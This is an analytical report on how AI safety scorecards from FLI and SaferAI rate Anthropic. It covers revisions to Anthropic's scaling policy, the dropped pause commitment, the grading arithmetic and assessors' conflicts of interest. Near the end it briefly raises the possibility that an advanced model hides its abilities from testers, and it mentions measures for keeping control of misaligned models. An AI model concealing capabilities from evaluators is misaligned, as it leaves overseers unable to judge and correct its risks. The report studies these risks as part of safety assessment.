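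Nobody has publicly established that Claude helped select the school, or that an error by Claude contributed to the strike. When the Institute finished collecting evidence in June, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied any involvement, and the American military was still investigating.

When Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike on 10 June, he said the military's use of Claude "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. If a human did approve the target, he is right about the rule on autonomous weapons. But human approval is only a real safeguard if the person has the time and information to notice a mistake, and Amodei also said he did not know how the military had used Claude.

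Reviewers praised Anthropic's red lines but criticised its "questionable military engagements", and the Institute recommends stronger safeguards for military use. Reviewers explicitly took military work into account only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google and xAI also supply the Pentagon. On the day of the Minab strike, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI for classified networks. After public criticism, it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance.

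## What did changes to Anthropic's scaling policy do to its scores?

Anthropic's revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) have not moved its scores in any consistent direction. SaferAI gave the company a lower score in July 2025 than in October 2024, partly because of a change in version 2.2. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has raised its grade for Anthropic's safety framework in every edition of its Index, including the one published after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

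| Version | Published | Main changes | Scores that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy | SaferAI: 2.2 out of 5 (October 2024) |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Fewer tests fixed in advance, and a broader exception for reckless competitors | FLI: D+ (December 2024) |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Weaker promise on insider threats | SaferAI: 35% (July 2025), 34% (December 2025). FLI: C (July 2025), C+ (December 2025) |
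| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral pause commitment; new risk reports, external review and safety roadmap | FLI: B- (July 2026) |

The FLI grades here are for the Safety Frameworks domain only.

Scores can also change when the policy doesn't. Anthropic did not revise the RSP between July and December 2025, but its score from FLI rose from 2.15 to 2.65. The panel had grown from six reviewers to eight, and Anthropic had filled in FLI's survey, which may have given the reviewers more to give credit for. SaferAI's score for the same policy moved by only one percentage point in those months.

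### Version 2.0 and fixed tests

SaferAI published its first ratings at the start of October 2024, about two weeks before version 2.0 came out. Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5, the highest of the six companies, and SaferAI called its score "moderate", as Chow reported. It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak". The researchers looked at how companies red-team their models and their strategies for modelling and reducing threats.

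Anthropic described version 2.0 as "more flexible and nuanced" in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The new version added capability thresholds and based its review process partly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It still committed Anthropic to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thought the new policy was weaker. He objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions of what it wanted to detect and achieve, which left outsiders to trust the company instead of checking its work.

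A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar complaint. The commenter said that employees would now design tests as they went along and report the results to the chief executive, who had a strong incentive to release models. The commenter also wished Anthropic had been more open about weakening the policy.

Some flexibility is useful, because a test chosen in 2023 may reveal little about a model built in 2025. But it also makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to self-replication. That is much easier to check than whether Anthropic's staff chose good tests and interpreted the results well.

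Anthropic also made it easier to relax its safeguards in response to competitors. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 replaced this with the broader marginal-risk clause that later counted against Anthropic in SaferAI's study.

### Version 2.2 and SaferAI's lower score

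In July 2025 SaferAI still ranked Anthropic first, with 35%, ahead of OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). TIME reported that Anthropic's score had fallen since 2024. The earlier score of 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, so it fell by about 9 percentage points.

SaferAI blamed part of the fall on version 2.2, which Anthropic published days before it released its Claude 4 models. The new version removed Anthropic's promise to protect against insider threats by the time it released models that capable. "That's very bad process," Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME. When a company drops a safeguard just before it is due, outsiders can't tell whether the company has good reasons to think the safeguard is unnecessary or has run out of time.

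SaferAI also said its method had become more detailed, and that this explained some of the differences from 2024. It had also stopped counting research papers and other documents outside the companies' policies. Google DeepMind's score fell too, and Campos said it scored low despite good safety research because it made few firm commitments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish a lot of safety research, so the narrower scope could lower their scores more. The 9-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much the RSP got worse.

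Stelling and colleagues warn that a company can hide a weakening of its framework by revising it without explanation. Their scoring offers limited protection against this because it measures the current text against fixed criteria, so a weakened promise loses marks only if it falls short of a criterion. Anthropic got full marks for how often it tests its models even though it had lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

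The law now makes unannounced revisions harder. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep a changelog that explains how and why they have changed their frameworks.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic explained its next major revision, version 3.0, at length. The new version lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

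For some risks, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends for the industry. One threshold covers models that could significantly help an expert team make new chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it already has, applied to a wider range of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying ways such an attack could happen and to recommend policies to governments. For the industry, it recommends protections that make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. That would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop theft by states.

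Whether Anthropic does more than its own plan depends on its competitors:

- If it is confident that other relevant developers are following the industry recommendations, it aims to follow them too.
- If it believes it has a significant lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed.
- If it has no such lead and its competitors are not following the recommendations, it can go ahead, but it has to explain its decision in a risk report.

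Under the earlier policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them in response to a competitor. Williams and Freund point out that the company now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them only if others do or if it is clearly ahead. They add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not carry out its own plan.

Anthropic also removed several commitments. The policy no longer refers to ASL-4 standards. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from it, as well as the earlier of its two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic had promised to make an affirmative case at that threshold, but this is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had in place.

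In return, it introduced new ways for outsiders to follow its decisions:

Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a **risk report** that assesses the overall risk from its models, the safeguards in place and its reasons for continuing. The reports cover all its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.

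**External review.** An outside expert must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. A model meets the first condition only if it can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The reviewer assesses the analysis, states any disagreements and judges whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic can also invite reviews that the policy does not require. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of the February report but does not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

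Anthropic will publish a safety roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grade its own progress. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower them merely because it has failed to reach them.

Williams and Freund welcome these additions, particularly the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before a company releases them. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

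### The argument over pausing

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that the public should care about the total risk from AI, not only the risk from one company's models. If a careful developer pauses and others continue, the careful developer may lose its ability to do safety research while the least careful companies set the pace.

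The case against pausing is only as strong as the evidence that competitors would become much more dangerous if Anthropic paused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic and a competitor each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 4, and that a pause would cut Anthropic's share to 0.5. If the competitor then took over Anthropic's customers and raised its own share to 4, the total would be 4.5, and the pause would have made the world less safe. If the competitor's share rose only to 2.5, the total would fall to 3.

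Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic will also judge for itself whether it still has a significant lead, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

A second argument is that a company has a reason to deny that its model has passed a threshold if passing it would force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. Separating the assessment of risk from the decision to pause could make the company more honest about the risk. This is a serious point, but the company could then admit that the risk is high and carry on anyway.

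Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that, in his personal view, Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast". Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that impression, and that some people now trust its commitments less as a result.

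Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest than to leave a promise in the policy that the company won't keep.

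But a promise can be useful even if the company might break it. Williams and Freund acknowledge that the pause commitment made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and they do not expect a worrying risk report to have the same effect. Losing the commitment troubled them less than it troubled others because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

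They also think that if Anthropic believes its own argument that it cannot act safely alone, it should push harder for regulation that binds every company. Its efforts seem to them to fall short. They suggest it could also have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, said in a statement published with its July 2026 Index that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Version 3.0 would let Anthropic report that the overall risk from AI is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed, but it is not a plan to do so.

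By June 2026, Anthropic had said it supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to FLI, Anthropic would do so only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Anthropic had not defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide. Its critics reply that it is helping to create the race it describes. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

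### Why the grade rose in July 2026

FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic in July 2026 was to reverse the change to its pause commitment. According to FLI's summary, reviewers thought the industry's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from a C+ to a B-.

Part of the explanation is that the quotation comes from a single reviewer, as the fuller account in the Future of Life Institute's report makes clear. One severe reviewer can't hold down an average alone. If one of five reviewers gave Anthropic a C and the other four gave it a B, its score would be

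(2.0 + 4 × 3.0) / 5 = 2.8,

which is a B-.

The rise may also have been tiny, since Anthropic had been only 0.05 points short of a B-. With five reviewers, a single change from a C+ to a B- would have added 0.08 points, enough to raise the grade.

The published comments best support the idea that added detail outweighed the lost promise. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and praised its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat modelling. They also gave it credit for the external reviews of risk reports, which were new in version 3.0.

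By July 2026, FLI's reviewers could consider Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework alongside version 3.2 of the RSP. Anthropic had published the framework after FLI's 8 November cutoff for the December 2025 evidence. The framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the RSP leaves out, and describes how Anthropic handles serious incidents. The RSP alone covers less than it did in version 2.2, but the two documents together cover more.

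FLI's grading scale also favours detail. To earn a B, a framework must cover the main areas of risk with defined thresholds and oversight, and have only minor gaps. A basic framework without clear thresholds or governance details gets a C. The scale does not mention pausing at any grade. A reviewer could therefore regret the lost commitment and still think the framework fitted a B better than before.

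The reviewers may have given Anthropic some credit for old promises. FLI's staff told them that Anthropic's yearly third-party check marked "a positive change from previous commitments", but version 2.2 of the policy had already promised one. The reviewers also praised the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, which was not new either.

The lost commitment did not clearly lower Anthropic's marks elsewhere. FLI's staff described the change in most detail under Existential Safety, where Anthropic's grade rose from a D to a D+.

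A change in the panel could also explain the rise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left after December 2025, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, joined. Nobody outside can calculate the effect without the individual grades. But if the new panel were simply more generous, companies that had not changed their frameworks should have gained too:

| Company | Revised its framework between the two editions? | December 2025 | July 2026 |
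|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | No | C+ | C+ |
| xAI | No | D+ | D |

OpenAI's grade stayed the same and xAI's fell, so there is no sign that grading became more lenient overall. This doesn't rule out a small effect, because OpenAI had about 2.55 in December and could have gained almost 0.15 without reaching a B-, while Anthropic needed only 0.05 to move up a grade. Weakening a pause commitment evidently did not decide the grade, since all three companies that revised their frameworks had done so, and two went up while one went down.

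The idea that reviewers weighted the domain differently has less support. The domain had the same four indicators in both editions, and FLI let reviewers choose their own weights both times. Individual reviewers may have changed their minds about what matters most, but FLI's published results can't show whether they did.

The grade is therefore reasonable evidence that reviewers found Anthropic's documents more complete, but poor evidence that the company's commitments had become safer overall, because the scale gives no special weight to pausing and the increase may have been only 0.05.

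### SaferAI's 2026 update

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to FLI. Its 34% was for version 2.2.

SaferAI's method does give marks for a pause commitment, so one can work out how much Anthropic stood to lose under the earlier criteria. The commitment belongs to risk analysis and evaluation, which makes up 25 points of the total. Anthropic scored 21% there, or about 5.25 points. Around 0.6 of those came from its risk tolerance and 0.3 from the link between its thresholds and safeguards. The pause commitment therefore earned at most

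5.25 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 4.35 points,

and probably much less, since the capability and safeguard thresholds also earned some of them. Losing every mark for pausing would have left Anthropic with at least 30%, well above the median of 18%. But its lead over OpenAI was only one point, so the loss could have cost it first place unless it gained marks for its risk reports and external review.

Anthropic published four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, as many as in the policy's first two and a half years. FLI's reviewers graded version 3.2, although version 3.3 had come out eight days before FLI stopped collecting evidence. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July.

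## How far can the scores be trusted?

Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index is fairly secure, but a slightly different panel could have given it a B- instead of a C+. Its first place in SaferAI's ratings is fragile, because a modest change in the weights would put OpenAI ahead.

### What companies choose to disclose

All three main scorecards depend largely on what companies publish, so a company can score well by being open as well as by being careful. In the Index, Information Sharing makes up a sixth of the overall grade. One of its ten indicators is whether a company answered the survey from the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

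Survey answers can also help a company's grades in other domains. Of the 35 questions, 16 concern whistleblowing, which reviewers grade under governance, and 6 concern outside testing, which they grade under risk assessment. A company gets credit for answering, and may get more credit for practices outsiders would not otherwise know about.

The five companies that answered the latest survey took the top five places in July 2026. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was the only American company that did not answer the previous survey. Meta came sixth in that edition, then answered the latest survey and rose to fourth. xAI answered in 2025 and came fourth, then did not answer in 2026 and fell to seventh.

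The survey may not have caused the changes. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and xAI faced reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of minors. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer surveys.

Openness can also lower a company's score. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a new model. Reviewers criticised OpenAI because the testing finished late, while companies that disclosed nothing about this avoided that criticism.

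FLI cannot check most of what companies tell it. For example, it says in its grading sheets that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its safety framework, but the evidence is Anthropic's own survey answer. FLI calls its reliance on official claims a significant limitation, given what is at stake.

Some important practices are missing from the Index because companies rarely disclose them. FLI does not grade how much a company invests in protecting its model weights. It looks instead at how the company assesses its models' hacking risks. FLI also acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

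SaferAI has a related problem because it checks whether a framework promises a practice but cannot tell whether the company would carry it out well. A company could set a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or hire auditors with too little expertise, and still score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this but defend their focus on written commitments, arguing that companies should document these practices publicly, so a low score probably means that the framework describes inadequate risk management.

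The Index's Current Harms domain probably depends least on companies' own accounts, since four of its nine indicators are results on outside researchers' benchmarks. Anthropic leads OpenAI in this domain by more than 0.4 points, so its first place reflects more than openness. But one reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Benchmark results are also weak evidence of whether a company could control a much more capable model.

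### Changing the weights

Without risk governance, SaferAI's averages would be

Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41) / 3 = 88 / 3 ≈ 29%

OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38) / 3 = 98 / 3 ≈ 33%.

OpenAI would rank first if SaferAI dropped governance from its ratings. It would also rank first if SaferAI cut governance's weight from 25% to less than about 19% and split the rest equally among the other three dimensions.

There are good reasons to count governance. Stelling and colleagues argue that clear roles and independent oversight can stop competitive pressure from gradually weakening safety practices. But nobody can show that governance deserves a weight of 25% rather than 18%, so SaferAI's ratings give little reason to rank Anthropic's framework above OpenAI's.

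A similar test for the Index leaves out the Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing domains. These have less to do with whether a company's models are dangerous, and they may overlap. FLI's description of the governance domain still mentions companies' "public and legislative messaging", although lobbying is now an indicator under Information Sharing. A reviewer who followed that description could mark OpenAI down twice for its lobbying.

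Converting Anthropic's letters for July 2026 back into numbers gives an average of 2.55. The same calculation for OpenAI, in the order Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Information Sharing, gives

(2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) / 6 = 2.10.

Anthropic leads by 0.45 on this measure, compared with 0.38 in the published scores. Without the last two domains, the averages are

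Anthropic: (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3) / 4 = 2.25

OpenAI: (2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3) / 4 = 1.975.

Anthropic's lead falls to about 0.28, but it stays first.

The letter grades are precise enough to show that lead exists, but not its exact size. OpenAI is ahead only in Risk Assessment, by less than 0.4 points. Anthropic is ahead by more than 0.4 in Current Harms, where its B- is worth at least 2.7 and OpenAI's C is worth less than 2.3. Anthropic also leads in the other two domains, so it must be ahead on the four together.

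The December 2025 edition allows a better estimate because FLI published its domain scores. Anthropic led by 0.36 overall, 0.28 in governance and 0.74 in information sharing. Its average lead in the other four domains was therefore

(6 × 0.36 − 0.28 − 0.74) / 4 ≈ 0.29.

### Shared evidence

Anthropic came first in FLI's Index, in SaferAI's ratings and on AI Lab Watch. The three results are not independent, because FLI uses SaferAI's material on safety frameworks and a list of research by Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch.

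The borrowed material bears on all of Safety Frameworks and on one of the four indicators in Existential Safety. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, it would affect about a fifth of the overall grade:

1/6 + (1/4 × 1/6) = 5/24 ≈ 21%.

An error in shared source material could affect more than one scorecard. If SaferAI overlooked a weakness in Anthropic's framework, for example, FLI's reviewers might overlook it too. The assessors also read many of the same company documents, so a misleading claim by Anthropic could improve its score on all three scorecards.

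However, Anthropic's first place in the Index does not depend on the borrowed material. Leaving out both Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety would increase its lead over OpenAI, calculated from the letter grades, from 0.45 to about 0.58.

FLI's reviewers also reach their own conclusions from the shared evidence. In December 2025 they gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, while SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. The agreement about Anthropic is still useful evidence, but it is weaker than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

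### Small panels and confidential grades

With only seven reviewers, one person's judgement can noticeably change a grade. FLI acknowledges that letting reviewers choose their own weights can make the grades less consistent.

Reviewers can also interpret missing evidence differently. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there.

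Scorers can disagree even on simple questions. The two scorers in the White House study by Wang and colleagues initially disagreed on 24% of their yes-or-no scores. Outsiders can't calculate a similar figure for the Index because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that five reviewers grade each domain and that their grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about two-thirds of a letter. If their errors were independent, the typical error in a domain score would be

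0.7 / √5 ≈ 0.31,

and the typical error in the average of six domains would be

0.31 / √6 ≈ 0.13.

A typical error of 0.13 points in one company's score would be about three times the 0.04 points by which Anthropic missed a B-. The typical error in the gap between two companies would be √2 × 0.13 ≈ 0.18 points, about half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

In practice, the same reviewers grade several domains and both companies. A strict reviewer could lower Anthropic's scores in several domains at once, so its overall grade is less certain than the example suggests. But that reviewer would probably lower OpenAI's scores too, so the gap between the companies should be more reliable.

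FLI's main safeguards are written grading scales that set the same standards for every company and grading sheets that let readers see the evidence the panel used. It also publishes some of the reviewers' comments. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but FLI could publish each reviewer's grades anonymously. Readers could then see whether a C+ reflected broad agreement or an average of As and Fs.

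SaferAI's staff do the scoring, but SaferAI publishes much more of its reasoning than FLI does. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of explanation and suggestions for their 780 scores. They admit that the boundary between a score of 25% and one of 50% is not always sharp, and they invite readers to reach their own conclusions. A reader who thinks Anthropic got too much credit for how often it runs tests can change that score and recalculate the total. Nobody outside FLI can do this with an individual reviewer's grade.

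### The assessors' own positions

FLI wants governments to restrict the companies it grades. In March 2023 it circulated a letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Max Tegmark told Kulp he wanted "an FDA for AI", meaning a regulator that would require companies to convince experts that their models are safe before selling them.

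In October 2025 FLI organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement also made strong public support a condition for lifting the ban. FLI then made endorsing the statement an indicator under Information Sharing in the Index. The Index's grading sheet describes the statement's broad support but doesn't mention that FLI organised it.

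This is a conflict of interest, since companies can improve their grades by supporting FLI's campaign. The indicator also fits poorly in a domain about sharing information, because a company could publish everything it knows about its models and still oppose a ban.

The effect on Anthropic's rank is probably negligible. Six of its employees had signed, compared with five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none of the three companies' leaders had. Zhang Peng of Z.ai was the only company chief to sign, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing.

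The indicator could have affected Anthropic's grade, however. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, moving from an F to an A on one of them would add

4.0 / (10 × 6) ≈ 0.07

points to the overall score. That would have been enough to give Anthropic a B-.

Some reviewers also have public positions on AI policy. Stuart Russell signed the superintelligence statement, according to Particle News' *700 leaders urge immediate halt to building superintelligent AI*. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI says it chose the panel for expertise and an "absence of conflicts of interest". A reviewer's policy views, though not a financial interest, could influence how harshly they judge a company that lobbies against safety laws.

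FLI's staff choose the indicators, the evidence and the panel, though they do not assign the grades. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering in 2026, called corporate self-governance "in itself inadequate" in an interview for *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Low grades support that argument, so any bias from FLI's views is more likely to lower the grades in general than to favour Anthropic.

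FLI also has an old connection to xAI through Elon Musk, who was an early supporter of the institute (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, Reuters). xAI now has an F, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest because it helped to write G42's framework and then scored it. G42 came third with 24%, but without its governance score it would have averaged about 20% and come fifth. SaferAI may have scored the framework fairly, but a company that gets help from its assessor can more easily learn what the assessor wants. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in their study. The conflict doesn't threaten Anthropic's position, since G42 finished ten points behind.

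### Criticism of the scorecards

Most of the published criticism is about what the scores mean. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned businesses that the grades are averages of expert opinion and do not certify that a particular model is safe to use. A company with good governance and disclosure may still sell a model that is easy to attack.

One of FLI's reviewers worried about "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that public ratings may encourage companies to make impressive commitments mainly for their reputations.

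Stelling and colleagues also criticise other assessments for giving no quantitative baseline for measuring progress. This was a fair criticism of the early editions of the Index, because FLI changed the indicators so much between them. The latest edition is easier to compare with the previous one because FLI kept all 35 indicators and added two. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, but its 2024 scores are not directly comparable with its later ones.

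When Stein-Perlman announced the new version of AI Lab Watch, one reader called it "silly to give a score based on guesswork". Oliver Habryka, who helped design the site, defended the numbers as a way to organise a large amount of text. He said they help readers find the areas where companies differ most or do especially badly. This is a reasonable use, but it doesn't require the scores to be accurate to the nearest percentage point.

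### How companies have responded

Companies have said little in public about the scores. Meta and xAI did not respond to TIME when the first Index came out in 2024. After the December 2025 edition, xAI sent Reuters the reply "Legacy media lies", which seemed to be automated. Anthropic, Meta and the three Chinese companies did not respond to Reuters.

OpenAI told Euronews that it tested its models rigorously, including with independent experts, and Google DeepMind pointed to its safety framework (Davies, 2025, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*). Neither company disputed a specific grade or FLI's method in its statement. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the grades are accurate, since a company may not want to draw attention to a bad mark.

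Tegmark told Kulp that companies had begun to take the Index more seriously, citing their survey responses and Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy. If he is right, the Index has made companies more transparent, which is useful in itself. But a higher grade may then partly reflect a company's effort to give FLI what it asks for.

### Anthropic's rank and its grade

Anthropic's lead in the Index would survive almost any reasonable choice of weights. Even if OpenAI were a full 0.4 points ahead in Risk Assessment, Anthropic's average lead in the other five domains would be

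(6 × 0.38 + 0.4) / 5 ≈ 0.54.

If those five domains continued to count equally, OpenAI would come first only if Risk Assessment made up more than

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.4) ≈ 57%

of the overall grade, instead of the current 17%. Anthropic has also ranked first in four editions, with changes to both the panel and the indicators. The main remaining doubt is whether companies are hiding something that would change the order, such as very good or very bad security.

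SaferAI's ratings support the weaker conclusion that Anthropic and OpenAI are practically tied and that both are clearly ahead of the rest. Even with the governance category excluded, Anthropic would be about 6 percentage points ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, which would tie for third at 23%.

Anthropic's C+ is much less secure than its rank in the Index, because one reviewer's opinion could have raised it to a B-. Larger changes are less likely, since Anthropic would have had to gain another 0.34 points for a B or lose more than 0.36 to fall to a C. Both are well over twice the typical error in the invented example. Under FLI's standard, it is reasonable to treat Anthropic as on the border between a C+ and a B-.

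## What do the low top scores say about the industry?

AI companies could score much higher by adopting commitments that their competitors have already made, but even then they would fall well short of the assessors' standards. A company that matched the best mark any company earned on each of SaferAI's criteria would score 51% overall. Anthropic leads with 34%, and the median is 18%.

### The peer ceiling

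Stelling and colleagues call this 51% the peer ceiling. For each of their 65 criteria, they take the highest mark that any of the twelve companies received, then combine these marks using the usual weights. The result is the score a framework would get if it matched the best company on every criterion.

| | Median | Anthropic | Peer ceiling | Anthropic's distance from the ceiling | Marks no company has earned |
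|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% | 26 | 25 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% | 13 | 46 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 26% | 47% | 21 | 53 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 21% | 28% | 7 | 72 |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **34%** | **51%** | **17** | **49** |

Anthropic is 66 points short of full marks. It could gain 17 of them by matching other companies' commitments, but no company has earned the other 49.

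Some practices Anthropic could copy come from companies that scored far below it. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, and Microsoft makes named senior executives responsible for managing risks. xAI, which scored 16% overall, describes in five steps how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues consider this the best risk modelling in any framework.

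On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, the five that the study defines as having the most capable models. Perhaps these five could learn from smaller developers. But a company with weaker models may find it easier to make ambitious promises, because it is less likely to have to keep them soon. If so, the top scores overstate what a leading company could both promise and do.

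The ceiling for risk analysis, on the other hand, looks too low. It is the same as OpenAI's own score of 28%, which would make sense only if no company had beaten OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension. Meta beat it on risk tolerance, by 22% to 16%, and Google DeepMind beat it on linking capability thresholds to safeguards, by 50% to 25%. These criteria carry 35% and 13% of the dimension's weight, so the ceiling should be at least

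28 + 0.35 × (22 − 16) + 0.13 × (50 − 25) ≈ 33%.

That would raise the overall ceiling to about 52%. G42 scored 90% for describing its security thresholds, where OpenAI scored 10%, and including G42's score would raise the ceiling a little more.

### What companies could copy and what nobody has written

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the low scores have different causes in different areas. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company with weak governance probably just hasn't adopted them. Risk analysis may require methods that nobody has invented yet, such as a reliable way to convert a model's test results into a probability of disaster.

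Risk treatment shows a similar pattern. The best scores are much lower for protection against misuse than for security, and lower still for measures to keep control of a misaligned model. OpenAI leads on those measures with 30%, and the median is 6%.

Companies could earn some of the 49 unearned points without new research, though. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside testers' reports, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk is acceptable. A company could make both commitments now, so the peer ceiling, which measures what companies have been willing to write down so far, is lower than it could be.

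Combining the best scores in the AI Safety Index gives a very different result. In July 2026 Anthropic led five of the six domains, and OpenAI led Risk Assessment by less than 0.4 points. A company with the best score in every domain would therefore get less than

2.66 + 0.4 / 6 ≈ 2.73,

which is a B- at most. In December 2025 Anthropic led every domain, so the best possible combination was its own score.

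This does not mean that Anthropic has little to learn from its competitors. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes grades for six broad domains, which hide differences between individual practices. In July, for example, FLI praised Google DeepMind's watermarking, which belongs to a domain that Anthropic leads. SaferAI's results look similar if one combines only the best scores in its four dimensions:

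(32 + 28 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 37.5%.

That is about 3 points more than Anthropic's score, compared with 17 points when one combines individual criteria.

### Is the standard too high?

The rest of the industry scores much lower than Anthropic. The nine scores in the July Index average 1.27, a D. Three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. In SaferAI's study, eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less.

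A score of 34% shows how far Anthropic's framework is from SaferAI's ideal. SaferAI took its criteria from other hazardous industries but scored only AI companies, so nobody knows what an airline or a nuclear operator would get on the same 65 criteria. The low scores therefore don't establish that AI companies manage risk far worse than companies in those industries. Anthropic's framework could be closer to a typical nuclear operator's than to SaferAI's ideal.

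Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from companies in other dangerous industries. They acknowledge that the low scores may partly reflect how young the industry is.

However, the older industries learned much of what they know from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI companies may not be able to do the same. Some harms could be global or irreversible. Models may gain dangerous abilities before safeguards are ready, and an advanced model might hide its abilities from the people testing it. Competition also rewards companies for moving quickly. If these concerns are right, the AI industry needs good risk management earlier in its development than aviation did.

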